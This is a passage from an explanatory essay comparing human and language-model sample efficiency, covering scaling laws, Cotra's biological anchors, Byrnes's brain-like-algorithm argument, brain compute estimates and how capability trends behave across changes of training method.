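Inheritance can't simply be extra data, either. If evolution had given each child the equivalent of D₀ tokens, the data term would be B/(D + D₀)^β. Explaining the whole gap would require D₀ to be about 1.4 trillion. A child's own 100 million words would then make almost no difference, so a newborn would predict English about as well as a ten-year-old. Whatever evolution supplied must make each word more informative, which is a property of the learning algorithm. Byrnes could then be right about the scaling law, but the brain's learning rule might have little to do with it.

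### Sights and sounds

A child also sees, hears and touches things. By one common estimate, the senses deliver about 10⁷ bits per second, or 10¹⁶ bits over 10⁹ seconds. Chinchilla's training text came to about 10¹³ bits, so on this count a person learns from 1,000 times as much data. But people consciously process only around 50 bits per second by some estimates, which makes 5 × 10¹⁰ bits over the same period, 200 times less than Chinchilla's training text. The two values of D differ by a factor of 200,000 and lead to opposite conclusions about whether people or Chinchilla need more data.

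Counting the images a person sees doesn't settle the matter. Someone who saw 60 frames a second for 80 years would see about 150 billion images, most of them nearly identical to the one before. Millidge estimated only 2.5 billion, but that is the number of seconds in 80 years.

This redundancy is Gwern's main objection to counting sensory data. Gwern adds that blind and deaf people often have normal general reasoning, and that training networks on images as well as text has not much improved their scaling exponents. Blind people's reasoning is strong evidence against any theory in which ability rises with the number of bits received, because losing sight removes a large part of the input. It doesn't rule out a smaller role for the senses, since a blind child can still touch a cup while hearing the word "cup", which a text-only network can't do.

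### Choosing what to learn

A learner that picks informative examples can in theory improve exponentially, which would be more than enough to explain the gap. Millidge thinks something like this gives people a better scaling law. Rare events may almost never appear in randomly chosen data, but a person who needs to know about one can look for it.

Gwern replies that children don't experiment efficiently. They watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game mostly at random, whereas an adult would be more systematic. The repetition may be less wasteful than it looks, since Kim and colleagues trained their best single networks on the same data 8 to 16 times. But repeating examples isn't the same as choosing informative ones, and children have limited control over the speech around them.

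BabyLM offers some indirect evidence. Neither arranging the training text from simple to complex nor using more speech addressed to children has consistently helped. Small GPT-2 models had the same BLiMP score whether they trained on transcripts of conversations with children or on Wikipedia. Methods that use the network's own predictions to order or mask the text have done better. But none of these networks could ask a question and get an answer, so the experiments test the order of the data more than the choice of it.

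### Very large networks on very little data

Larger networks generally learn more from each token, and a brain is far larger relative to its data than any language model. Gwern proposes that this explains how the brain learns so much from so little data, and that researchers could copy it by training a network of 10 trillion to more than 100 trillion parameters on about 100 million carefully chosen words.

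The idea builds on grokking, an effect seen in small networks trained on arithmetic. Such a network first memorises its training problems and fails on new ones, but if training continues for long enough, especially with weight decay, it can switch to a general method that solves both. Gwern thinks ordinary language models stop at something like the memorising stage. Repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate might move a network away from a memorised solution, and a huge number of parameters would give it more ways to reach a better one. The resulting network should remember little of its training text but generalise unusually well, much as people do.

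If Gwern is right, matching the brain's sample efficiency requires running backpropagation, or something like it, in conditions that nobody has tried at scale, rather than finding a different learning rule.

The evidence so far gives limited support. Kim and colleagues trained networks on 200 million tokens with strong weight decay and found that a network's loss exceeded the limit that networks approach as they grow by about 0.05/N, where N is the number of parameters in billions. A network with 1.4 billion parameters is within 0.04 of that limit, so making it as large as a brain would lower its loss by almost nothing. Ensembles gain more, but a single network with 300 million parameters, trained partly on text generated by an ensemble eight times its size, kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit, so size seems to help mostly during training.

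Gwern could reply that these experiments didn't use the proposed learning-rate cycles, and that average loss doesn't show progress on hard problems. Both points are fair, but they make the proposal difficult to refute, because Gwern expects disappointing results early in training. The most useful suggestion is a test on small networks, which needs little compute. Researchers would measure error only on the hardest arithmetic problems and check whether the new training method has a steeper exponent there, even if it is worse on average.

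### Do brains and networks share one curve?

Jacob Cannell, another AI blogger, argued in 2022 that the choice of algorithm matters much less than Byrnes supposes. In his view, the capability of any reasonably efficient learner depends on its total training compute, which is the number of operations it performs per second multiplied by the time it spends learning. Cannell ranked brains and artificial networks together by this measure. From lowest to highest, the brains were those of the roundworm, honey bee, lizard, cat, raven and human. The language model Chinchilla ranked just below the parts of the human brain that handle language.

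The ordering is plausible but can't provide a scaling law. A bee and a language model have no test in common, so Cannell ranked capability by judgement. Neurons, synapses and compute also all increase roughly together from roundworms to humans, so the same ranking would support a law based on any of them. There are also exceptions, such as long-finned pilot whales, which have more than twice as many cortical neurons as people. Cannell's explanations for their lack of technology are reasonable, but all involve factors other than compute: a shorter development, a poorer learning environment and the absence of a culture that passes on knowledge through language.

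Even if the brain and deep networks share a compute curve, they may not share a data curve. Cannell estimates that the brain's language areas use about as much training compute as Chinchilla, but have 50 times as much storage and learn from less than a hundredth as much text. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with that split should perform much worse than Chinchilla. If the two are about equally good at language, then either sensory experience counts as training data or the brain follows a different scaling law. Cannell's claim is therefore compatible with Byrnes's.

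Millidge compared parameters instead. The main language areas take up roughly 6% of the cortex, which Millidge converted to 400 to 700 billion parameters, though 6% of 16 billion neurons would give nearly a trillion at about 1,000 parameters per neuron. Millidge judged that the largest language models of 2022, which were about this size, had roughly human language skills, so the brain and deep networks seemed to have similar scaling laws for parameters.

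The same method gives very different results for the senses. Millidge estimated the brain's hearing areas at up to a trillion parameters, while a speech-recognition network with 1.2 billion came close to human accuracy. The estimate for the visual areas was 3 to 5 trillion, compared with at most 12 billion for the image networks. Millidge suggests that brains may be inefficient at these tasks or may do much more with sights and sounds than the networks do. Either way, one synapse corresponds to about one parameter in language and perhaps a thousandth of one in hearing, so there is no fixed ratio on which to base a scaling law.

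Millidge has a good argument that the laws for data differ. Small and large mammals probably receive similar amounts of visual experience, yet the visual cortex has kept getting larger through evolution. Under the Epoch AI constants, increasing a network from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ parameters with 100 million tokens would lower the loss by only 0.008. A human brain uses up to a quarter of the body's energy, which is a lot for so small an improvement. Larger brains must gain more than that from their experience, unless the extra synapses serve some other purpose, such as coping with noisy neurons and cell death.

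### Why one brain can't give a slope

Suppose a person who has heard 100 million words had the same data term as Chinchilla, 0.075. Either a coefficient B about 1/33 of a transformer's or an exponent of 0.56 instead of 0.37 would explain this. The table shows how many tokens a transformer would need for each word the person hears, with B measured in single tokens.

| Explanation | B | Exponent | At 10⁸ words | At 10⁹ words | At 10¹⁰ words |
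|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better coefficient | 63 | 0.37 | 14,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Better exponent | 2,085 | 0.56 | 14,000 | 46,000 | 150,000 |

The two explanations give the same result for the person, but their results for a machine with the same algorithm and 100 times the data differ by a factor of 11. Many mixtures of the two would fit the person equally well. Choosing between them would require measuring the same kind of learner with other amounts of data.

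Comparing a human brain with a mouse's, which has about one-thousandth as many neurons, changes N, D and the algorithm all at once, because a mouse also has a shorter life, different senses and different instincts. Comparisons among primates are more promising because their brains seem to share the same basic design. Even for primates, as Millidge concedes, nobody has an objective measure of intelligence that works across species. Without one, researchers can say that more neurons tend to go with more ability, but not how much ability increases with neuron count.

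Comparing people avoids that problem but raises others. Human brains don't vary much in size, and Gwern notes that size has only a small effect on intelligence. This is weak evidence about the exponent, because a data-limited transformer would also gain little from added size. Doubling its parameters from 10¹⁴ would lower its loss by about 0.001. The amount of speech children hear varies more. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of Tsimane children in Bolivia, who hear very little speech addressed to them. But children who hear less speech also differ in their families, schooling and genes, so a curve fitted across them would mix the effects of these differences with the effect of speech.

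Researchers could come closest to a real learning curve by giving the same children a grammar test at several ages, estimating how many words each had heard by then, and giving the same test to networks trained on matching amounts. The range of word counts would be narrow, because a child who hears 10 million words a year reaches the lower BabyLM limit at about age one, too young to take the test, and takes until age ten to hear ten times as many. The child's brain would also be changing as it developed, which would distort the scaling exponent.

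## The dispute over what a brain-like algorithm would cost to train

Cotra's 2020 forecast contains two very different estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The neural network anchor uses the scaling laws of deep networks and gives about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra gave it little weight, but Byrnes replied that it would be the better guide if researchers discovered how the brain learns.

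### The neural network anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put 65% of her confidence in three versions of the neural network anchor. All three start with the cost of running the model. She took the brain to perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assumed a transformative model would need ten times as many, since its architecture would probably be less sophisticated. In ordinary networks, running cost and parameter count rise together. At the usual ratio, 10¹⁶ FLOP per second implies about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which is within the range of estimates for the brain's synapses. The training compute is then

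**C = F × H × K N^s**

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, where a subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. K N^s is the number of examples needed to train a model with N parameters. H is the effective horizon length, or how many subjective seconds each example takes. Epoch AI explains it as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, this can be measured almost at once, but training a model to get better at mastering new skills might take months of experience per example. Cotra thought horizon lengths from one second to several years were possible, and called this range her biggest uncertainty.

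The exponent s sets how fast the data requirement grows with model size. Under compute-optimal training, it equals α/β, the ratio of the two exponents in L(N, D), which is 0.95 with the Epoch AI constants. Cotra, writing two years before Chinchilla, used about 0.8.

A forecaster who had replicated her model later updated the replica with Hoffmann and colleagues' results. The update increased the estimated number of examples needed to train a trillion-parameter model from about 160 billion to 21.2 trillion, and increased s to 1. The table shows what each version implies for a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, using one central value for each quantity.

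| Time per example | FLOP, old rule (1.5 × 10¹³ examples) | FLOP, updated rule (6.4 × 10¹⁵ examples) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 1.9 × 10³³ |
| One day | 1.3 × 10³⁴ | 5.5 × 10³⁶ |
| One year | 4.8 × 10³⁶ | 2.0 × 10³⁹ |

Cotra used broad probability distributions rather than single values, so her medians differ somewhat from these. The update multiplies every figure in the table by about 420. In the full replica, the median rose by a factor of roughly 300. The steeper exponent accounts for only a factor of three, because 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters is 300 times a trillion and 300^0.2 is about 3. The rest comes from the higher data requirement at a trillion parameters.

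New measurements of transformers therefore moved the forecast by a factor of hundreds, and a different kind of learner could move it much further. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* notes that the exponents measured for tasks other than language already vary widely, and that many are probably wrong even though excellent teams ran the experiments.

### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor does not depend on a scaling law. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary, to get a median of 10²⁷ FLOP.

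She had several reasons for the multiplier. Existing systems needed far more experience than a person gets. By her count, GPT-3 read the equivalent of 100 lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Manufactured objects also tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts. Babies may also be born with expectations about faces, language and physical objects that a machine would have to acquire.

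Even with the multiplier, Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5%, partly because it contradicts the neural network anchor. With 30-second examples and the old data rule, the neural network anchor gives 4.6 million times as much compute as one human lifetime. Only a factor of ten comes from the extra compute needed to run the model. The rest comes from experience, since the model would need 460,000 human lifetimes of it. Cotra saw no reason to expect machine learning to need that much less data than usual within a few years.

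Her other main reason was that if a few hundred or a few thousand times AlphaStar's training compute could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. AlphaStar used about 10²³ FLOP in 2019 and cost around $1 million to train.

Both objections are strong, but they concern the algorithms of 2020. Cotra's estimates were explicitly conditional on those algorithms. She allowed for later progress separately, though Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that she allowed for too little. Her 5% is therefore not an estimate of how likely a brain-like algorithm is to take little compute to train.

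### Byrnes's reply

*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* rests on four premises:

- The key to human intelligence is a learning algorithm.
- That algorithm differs in kind from deep neural networks, and isn't just another architecture.
- People are capable of understanding it, but nobody does yet.
- Someone will eventually work it out and use it to build transformative AI, before any other approach gets there.

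Byrnes adopted these assumptions for the sake of argument and offered no evidence for them. He told a critic that he was claiming only that the conclusion follows if the assumptions are true. He also acknowledged that Cotra had more or less rejected them, so "disagree" might be the wrong word.

Given the premises, Cotra's objections are much weaker. If the brain's algorithm isn't a deep network, there is no reason to assume it has a deep network's data requirements. Companies haven't used it to build transformative AI because nobody has discovered it.

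Byrnes also rejected the factor of 1,000. He argued that if engineers run an algorithm similar to the brain's on similar data, they should get a similarly capable system from a similar amount of experience. He also argued that the 10¹⁵ figure already includes the extra computation needed to imitate biology in silicon, because it is an estimate of the computer arithmetic needed to match a brain. Adding a further penalty for human engineering would therefore count the same inefficiency twice.

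He thought the right factor was probably well below one, because simulating a brain is a wasteful way to run its algorithm. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly much faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, some circuits of about 30 neurons only produce a repeating rhythm. A programmer who knew this could replace such a circuit with one line of code that computes a sine wave.

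The double-counting argument works only if the engineers have the complete algorithm. A partial copy could learn more slowly than a brain. If it did, a multiplier would again be appropriate, this time to account for the extra experience the copy needed.

#### Ten million dollars and ten years

Cotra had estimated that 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019. Byrnes's factor was below one, so he concluded that training could plausibly cost less than that, using "plausibly" to mean a probability above about 25%. In that case, the world would already have far more hardware than it needed and lack only the algorithm, a situation forecasters call a hardware overhang.

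He also thought it plausible that the algorithm would reach industrial use less than ten years after its discovery. Deep learning took about seven years to get from AlexNet, the image network that made deep learning famous in 2012, to the billion-parameter GPT-2 in 2019. A new algorithm could reuse much of the hardware, money and expertise, so he guessed it would take three to six years. Training would add some time, but AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP took only 14 days. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would take 140 days, with the system processing about 80 seconds of experience per second.

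A brain has its experiences one after another, however, and a learner that had to do so might not run so fast. A commenter replied that speed hardly matters, because many copies could learn in parallel and pool what they learned, as game-playing systems do. Byrnes partly agreed, saying that copies could study trucks and baking separately but that some subjects must be learned in order, such as multiplication before exponentiation. Dividing the learning among copies affects the calendar time more than the cost, since ten copies that each learn for a year use as much compute as one that learns for ten years.

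Byrnes expected training to take as few as one or two full runs, because OpenAI had chosen GPT-3's settings from smaller experiments and then trained it once. This works only when engineers can predict the results of large runs from small ones. His low total therefore depends on the new algorithm following a predictable scaling law, even if that law differs from the transformer's. If it didn't, and engineers needed 1,000 full-size runs to get the settings right, they would use 10²⁷ FLOP after all.

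### How much compute the brain uses

Both lifetime figures depend on the brain's FLOP per second, which nobody can measure directly. The usual source is a report that Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked. Carlsmith estimated the figure from the number of signals that cross synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and 10¹⁵ is the middle of that range.

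Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argued for the low end. He preferred 10¹⁴ synapses and one FLOP per signal, partly because one plausible account of how neurons process their inputs requires only simple logic. He then lowered the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100 to account for efficient programming, but did not justify that number. He treated 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a cautious upper limit. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. He therefore gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AI as good at science as John von Neumann, at human speed, once engineers had spent a few years improving the algorithm.

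Few forecasters agreed with Byrnes. The median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for human-level AI five years after its first demonstration, or about 3,000 times Byrnes's limit. Byrnes thought his standard was more demanding than Metaculus's.

The weakest part of the estimate is the hardware comparison. A commenter on the Alignment Forum objected that the card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full matrices, whereas signals in the brain are sparse. Most synapses are silent at any moment, and a graphics card can't skip them efficiently. The card's memory is also a problem. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit in the 16 gigabytes he assumed for the card. After a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, Byrnes raised the limit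 to about 100 gigabytes. That exceeds the card's memory, but he kept his headline probabilities.

Running a trained system also takes much less computation than training one, as Carlsmith's report points out. Thirty-two years at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is 10²³ FLOP, which would take an RTX 4090 about 38 years at full speed. Byrnes's unexplained factor of 100 would cut that to less than five months. The claim that a gaming PC would be enough for training therefore depends almost entirely on this factor, which is the least supported number in the estimate. The claim that existing data centres would be enough is much safer, since GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 human lifetimes at the central estimate.

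#### The missing training bill

Byrnes noticed an odd mismatch between brains and AI. Raising a person to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky extrapolated from language models and estimated the same ratio for AI at several hundred million.

Carl Shulman has proposed that brains and transformers follow the same scaling law. On his account, the compute-optimal amount of learning for a brain of human size would take millions of years. Early humans died long before that, so evolution produced large brains that were undertrained for their size.

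Byrnes thought this was partly right but doubted it was most of the explanation. He thought the brain's real memory capacity was too small for the explanation to hold, and that the cortex learns so differently from a transformer that the Chinchilla laws were unlikely to apply "even approximately". Shulman's explanation must also account for why the brain does so well with so little data. The Chinchilla formula predicts a very high loss for such a learner, although it is known to overestimate loss when data is scarce.

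### Do the premises hold?

The objection that Byrnes leaves out evolution's work challenges the premise that a learning algorithm is the key. In its strongest version, evolution resembles a training run over millions of lifetimes, and a newborn inherits the result. An engineer who copied only the learning algorithm would have to repeat that run. Byrnes disagrees because he thinks evolution mostly tuned architecture and settings, which a small team could find by trial and error. The small size of the genome supports his view, but even a short list of settings can take a lot of compute to find. How much it takes depends again on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones.

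The premise that the algorithm differs in kind has the most evidence against it. *Brain Efficiency*, by Jacob Cannell, treats deep learning as a successful case of reverse engineering the brain, and predicts that human-level AI will use compute and data in predictably brain-like ways. O'Reilly's theory of the cortex also counts against the premise. Others have noted that several recent architectures match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests they may all face the same limit. But all of these architectures learn by backpropagation, so the limit might apply only to deep learning, not to learning in general.

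It also matters that nobody has found a learning rule better than backpropagation. The best brain-inspired rules tested at scale roughly match it, and the rest do worse. Byrnes can answer that these failures are expected if the right algorithm is still undiscovered. But they would be expected in any year before the discovery, so they can never be strong evidence against his premise and shouldn't be taken as evidence for it. He later compared the situation to the Riemann hypothesis, which had stayed unproved for more than a century despite a large prize, to show that talented people can fail to find valuable ideas.

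A commenter on the 2021 post said that biology might justify the first two premises but didn't see what could justify the others. The commenter suggested that the brain's algorithm might be a tangle of special cases that no human could understand. Byrnes agreed that the situation would then be different, because researchers would have to search automatically through a huge space of possible algorithms. The one they found might be nothing like the brain's, and its compute requirements would be much harder to guess.

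#### What has to be copied to learn as efficiently as a person

Byrnes called it obvious that brain-like algorithms would be as sample-efficient as a brain. Whether this is obvious depends on how broadly one defines "algorithm".

Broadly defined, a brain-like algorithm includes the brain's architecture, its inborn settings and drives, and the way a child chooses what to look at and whom to ask. An exact copy of all these, given a child's experiences, should learn about as fast as a child. Almost nobody would dispute this, but the broad definition makes the algorithm much harder to discover, because researchers would have to work out every part that matters. Narrowly defined, the algorithm is only the rule by which the cortex changes its synapses. A few papers might be enough to describe that rule, but it might not match human sample efficiency on its own. One critic of Byrnes's later work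 suspected that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and that the important differences lie in older parts of the brain, which have no counterpart in a language model.

Byrnes uses the narrow sense when he argues that people will understand the algorithm, and the broad sense when he predicts what it will do. He could justify the switch by showing that the parts outside the cortex are few and simple. He thinks they are, but neuroscientists haven't settled the question.

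Byrnes's claim also depends on the kind of data a brain-like learner would need. If it needed tens of thousands of hours of handling real objects and talking to people, training would be slow even with cheap compute. He considered such a requirement very unlikely and expected videos, books and virtual environments to be enough.

### No reason to assume the same law, or a better law?

Byrnes claims only that nobody should assume a different kind of algorithm follows the transformer's scaling law, which leaves open whether the other algorithm's law is better or worse. The blogger lsusr, prompted partly by Byrnes's post, made a stronger claim in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* (2021). According to lsusr, the brain uses a "radically different core learning algorithm that scales much better" as training data grows, and a handful of scientific papers could describe it.

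lsusr deliberately left out the technical reasons, so there is no argument to assess. When a reader asked how confident the prediction was, lsusr answered "at least 10%". Another reader gave the claim about scaling a 60% chance, but put well under 5% on lsusr's further prediction that the algorithm would be running at scale within ten years of publication. The two beliefs are compatible. An algorithm can have an excellent scaling law and still be very hard to build.

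The weak claim is nearly right, but "no reason" slightly overstates it, because the statistics of the data give some reason to expect competent learners trained on the same data to share a data exponent. But the cost of training depends at least as much on the coefficient, and theories based on those statistics predict almost nothing about it. A learner with the transformer's exponent and a much better coefficient could need thousands of times less data, which would make the neural network anchor an unreliable guide to its training cost.

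The weak claim alone, though, doesn't show that training would be cheap, because it removes one estimate without replacing it. The $10 million figure comes from the lifetime anchor and the assumption that engineers can copy whatever makes people efficient.

Byrnes's argument needs very little information about scaling. One human brain isn't enough to determine the slope of a scaling law, but it does show that some learner reaches human ability with a human's size and experience, which is enough to estimate the cost of matching people. Predicting how much a hundred times more experience would improve the learner requires the slope, which Byrnes's argument doesn't provide. lsusr's claim would answer that question if there were evidence for it.

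### The 2025 restatement and the replies

In 2025 Byrnes restated the argument, this time as his own view. He argued that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the cortex contains and language models lack. He guessed that human-level AI would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch, and at least 1,000 times less training compute than the largest language model of 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would take an RTX 4090 nearly eight years, so training on one card in a matter of months would require at least ten times less compute than that.

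His evidence that scaling laws differ between algorithms was Kaplan and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and transformers, which have different scaling curves. Later work strengthens this example. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* started from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In the team's tests on small models, the main innovations accounted for less than a factor of ten. Most of the rest came from changes whose advantage grows with compute, according to MIT FutureTech's summary of the research, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The most important of these changes was the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

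So a new architecture changed the scaling law, even though both networks learned by backpropagation. This is good evidence for the weak claim. It fits less well with the claim about the gaming card, since the transformer's advantage was smallest on small budgets.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave the most detailed reply. He argued that the first version of a new approach is nearly always poor. Early brain-like systems might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, so they would appear on the largest clusters long before anyone could train one on a gaming card. He also expected developers to combine them with language models, which would make the change more gradual. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, before any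 larger group had built powerful AI.

Another critic argued that evolution can only build on things that already work, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many improvements that were each useful when they appeared. If there are 20 of them, researchers might find a few, get a mediocre system, and spend years on the rest. Byrnes answered that a mediocre system would attract no attention, because language models would already do everything it could do. By the time a brain-like system did something new, it would be nearly complete. His reply is reasonable about when people would notice, but it implies that much of the work, and perhaps much of the spending, would come earlier.

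Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, returned to the question of how bad a first version would be. He estimated that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms had improved the efficiency of language models less than tenfold since 2018. He took this as modest evidence that researchers quickly get close to the best version of an approach. One of his examples was nanochat, a model that matches GPT-2 but cost $73 to train instead of about $43,000. He guessed that this 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (6 times), better learning algorithms (5 times), better use of the hardware (2.5 times) and better data (8 times).

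By one estimate, 3 × 10²³ FLOP cost about $200,000 in 2025, so the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime would cost roughly $700,000. If an early brain-like system were as inefficient as Greenblatt suggests, it would need 10²⁷ FLOP, the same as Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, and would cost around $700 million. If it had only as much room for improvement as GPT-2 did, excluding gains from hardware and data, it would need about 12 times the compute of a human lifetime and would cost about $8 million.

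## Extrapolating current trends across a change of algorithm

AI forecasters extrapolate two kinds of curve, and a new learning algorithm would affect them differently. One is the scaling law of a single method, such as the Chinchilla formula for transformers. The other is the industry-wide trend, such as the best benchmark score each year by any method. If developers switched to a brain-like algorithm, the constants fitted to transformers would no longer describe the new systems, but the industry-wide trend might continue as before, since it already spans several changes of method.

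### The trend in 2026

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Extending a line through the 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026 gives a best score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174.

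The switch to reasoning models is a small test of how such a trend behaves when methods change. One of the first, o1-mini, scored only about four points above the line for older models, but the slope then more than doubled. Extending the old line to June 2026 gives a best score of about 144, whereas Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which used data back to December 2021, found a similar change, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Reasoning models are still deep networks that learn by backpropagation, so the switch to them was a much smaller change than the one Byrnes had in mind.

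### Would a new method start where the old one stalls?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he thinks current trends remain the best guide even if human-level AI needs a new paradigm. He first estimates how long that paradigm might take to arrive, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In one version that matches his figures, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years after already waiting *a* years is *a*/(*a* + *t*).

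Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important discovery within three years, a 50% chance within nine, and a 25% chance that it takes more than 27. For a discovery as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. Each estimate rests on a single interval. Alexander expects discoveries to come sooner than the rule predicts, because the number of AI researchers is growing fast.

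He then argues that the trend would probably survive the change. Developers won't risk an unproven method while making language models larger keeps improving them. If the improvement stopped, they would spend a few months testing the alternatives "that they already have lying around". Scaling would then resume where it left off, at about the same rate.

The level of performance will probably stay continuous when the algorithm changes. If developers test both methods as their budgets grow, and switch when the new one starts to perform better, they will switch near the point where the two curves cross and the methods perform equally well. The slope can still change there, as it did after the switch to reasoning models.

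The argument also depends on a suitable method being available when the old one stalls. Byrnes assumed that nobody yet understands the brain's algorithm. If that is right, the algorithm may not be among the available alternatives, and progress could stall for years while computers kept getting bigger, then restart with a jump.

### How Cotra's forecast fared

Cotra's 2020 forecast is a useful test of industry-wide extrapolation. She estimated how much computation transformative AI would need and when "effective compute" would reach that level. Effective compute is the physical computation in a training run multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, her forecast implied that it would grow about 3.6 times a year, but it actually grew about 10.7 times a year. Over five years, the higher rate produces about 230 times as much effective compute as the lower one.

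Algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Cotra expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%, or threefold. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. She assumed slower progress than that, partly because nobody could yet optimize directly for a transformative task. She also said she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

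Her original forecast centred on the 2050s. When John Crox put the observed growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected that some new paradigm would make the whole calculation irrelevant, but none had by 2026. Alexander counts only two kinks in the trends, one around 2010 in the size of training runs and one around 2024 in the length of tasks that AI can complete. He considers the second too small to count as the break Yudkowsky predicted. Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's dates were too late, because if deep learning didn't succeed before the 2050s, researchers would find something better by then. So far deep learning has moved faster than Cotra expected.

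This is decent evidence for extrapolating effective compute while methods change gradually. It provides little evidence about a switch away from deep learning, since no such switch happened. It is also a little worrying that a forecaster who was right about the paradigm could still be so far off because of one growth rate.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a compute multiplier. If an old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 10²⁰, the multiplier is 3. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how fast this multiplier had grown, using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They replaced N and D in the Chinchilla formula with effective quantities that grow with the year of publication, Y:

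**N_eff = N e^(a(Y − Y₀)), D_eff = D e^(b(Y − Y₀))**

Y₀ is a reference year, and the fitted rates a and b describe how fast algorithms improved. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. The transformer itself reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7, with an interval of 3 to 46.

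Ho and colleagues' main model gives every algorithm the same exponents, so progress can shift the curve sideways but can't change its slope. Versions with changing exponents fitted the data almost as well. They warned that gains might depend on scale, and noted that they did not directly observe a 22,000-fold gain anywhere in their data.

#### Why one multiplier misleads

A single multiplier describes two learners only if their exponents are equal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by training transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes on the same web text. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, the team fitted these curves:

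**Transformer: 86.2 C^(−0.093)**

**LSTM: 39.7 C^(−0.067)**

The table uses these constants to work out the transformer's advantage in two ways.

| Compute C (FLOP) | LSTM compute needed to match a transformer trained with C, as a multiple of C | Factor by which a transformer needs less than C to match an LSTM trained with C |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 15 | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 91 | 26 |
| 10²² | 3,200 | 340 |

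The multiplier grows with scale because the two learners have different exponents. With equal exponents, every number in the table would be the same. This growth also makes "the gain at 10²² FLOP" ambiguous by a factor of about ten, depending on which learner has the 10²² FLOP.

The bottom row is a very long extrapolation. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticizes the study for extending its curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The team estimated that all the innovations it considered, including the transformer, gave a 3,360-fold gain at the scale of 2023. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The team acknowledges that better tuning might also improve the LSTM's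 curve. The finding that transformers scale more steeply is more secure than the size of the gain, because an earlier study of speech models also found steeper scaling for transformers.

Most of the other changes barely affected the slope. A transformer without the main design improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. In the small-scale tests, the individual gains multiplied together would give a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the combined changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

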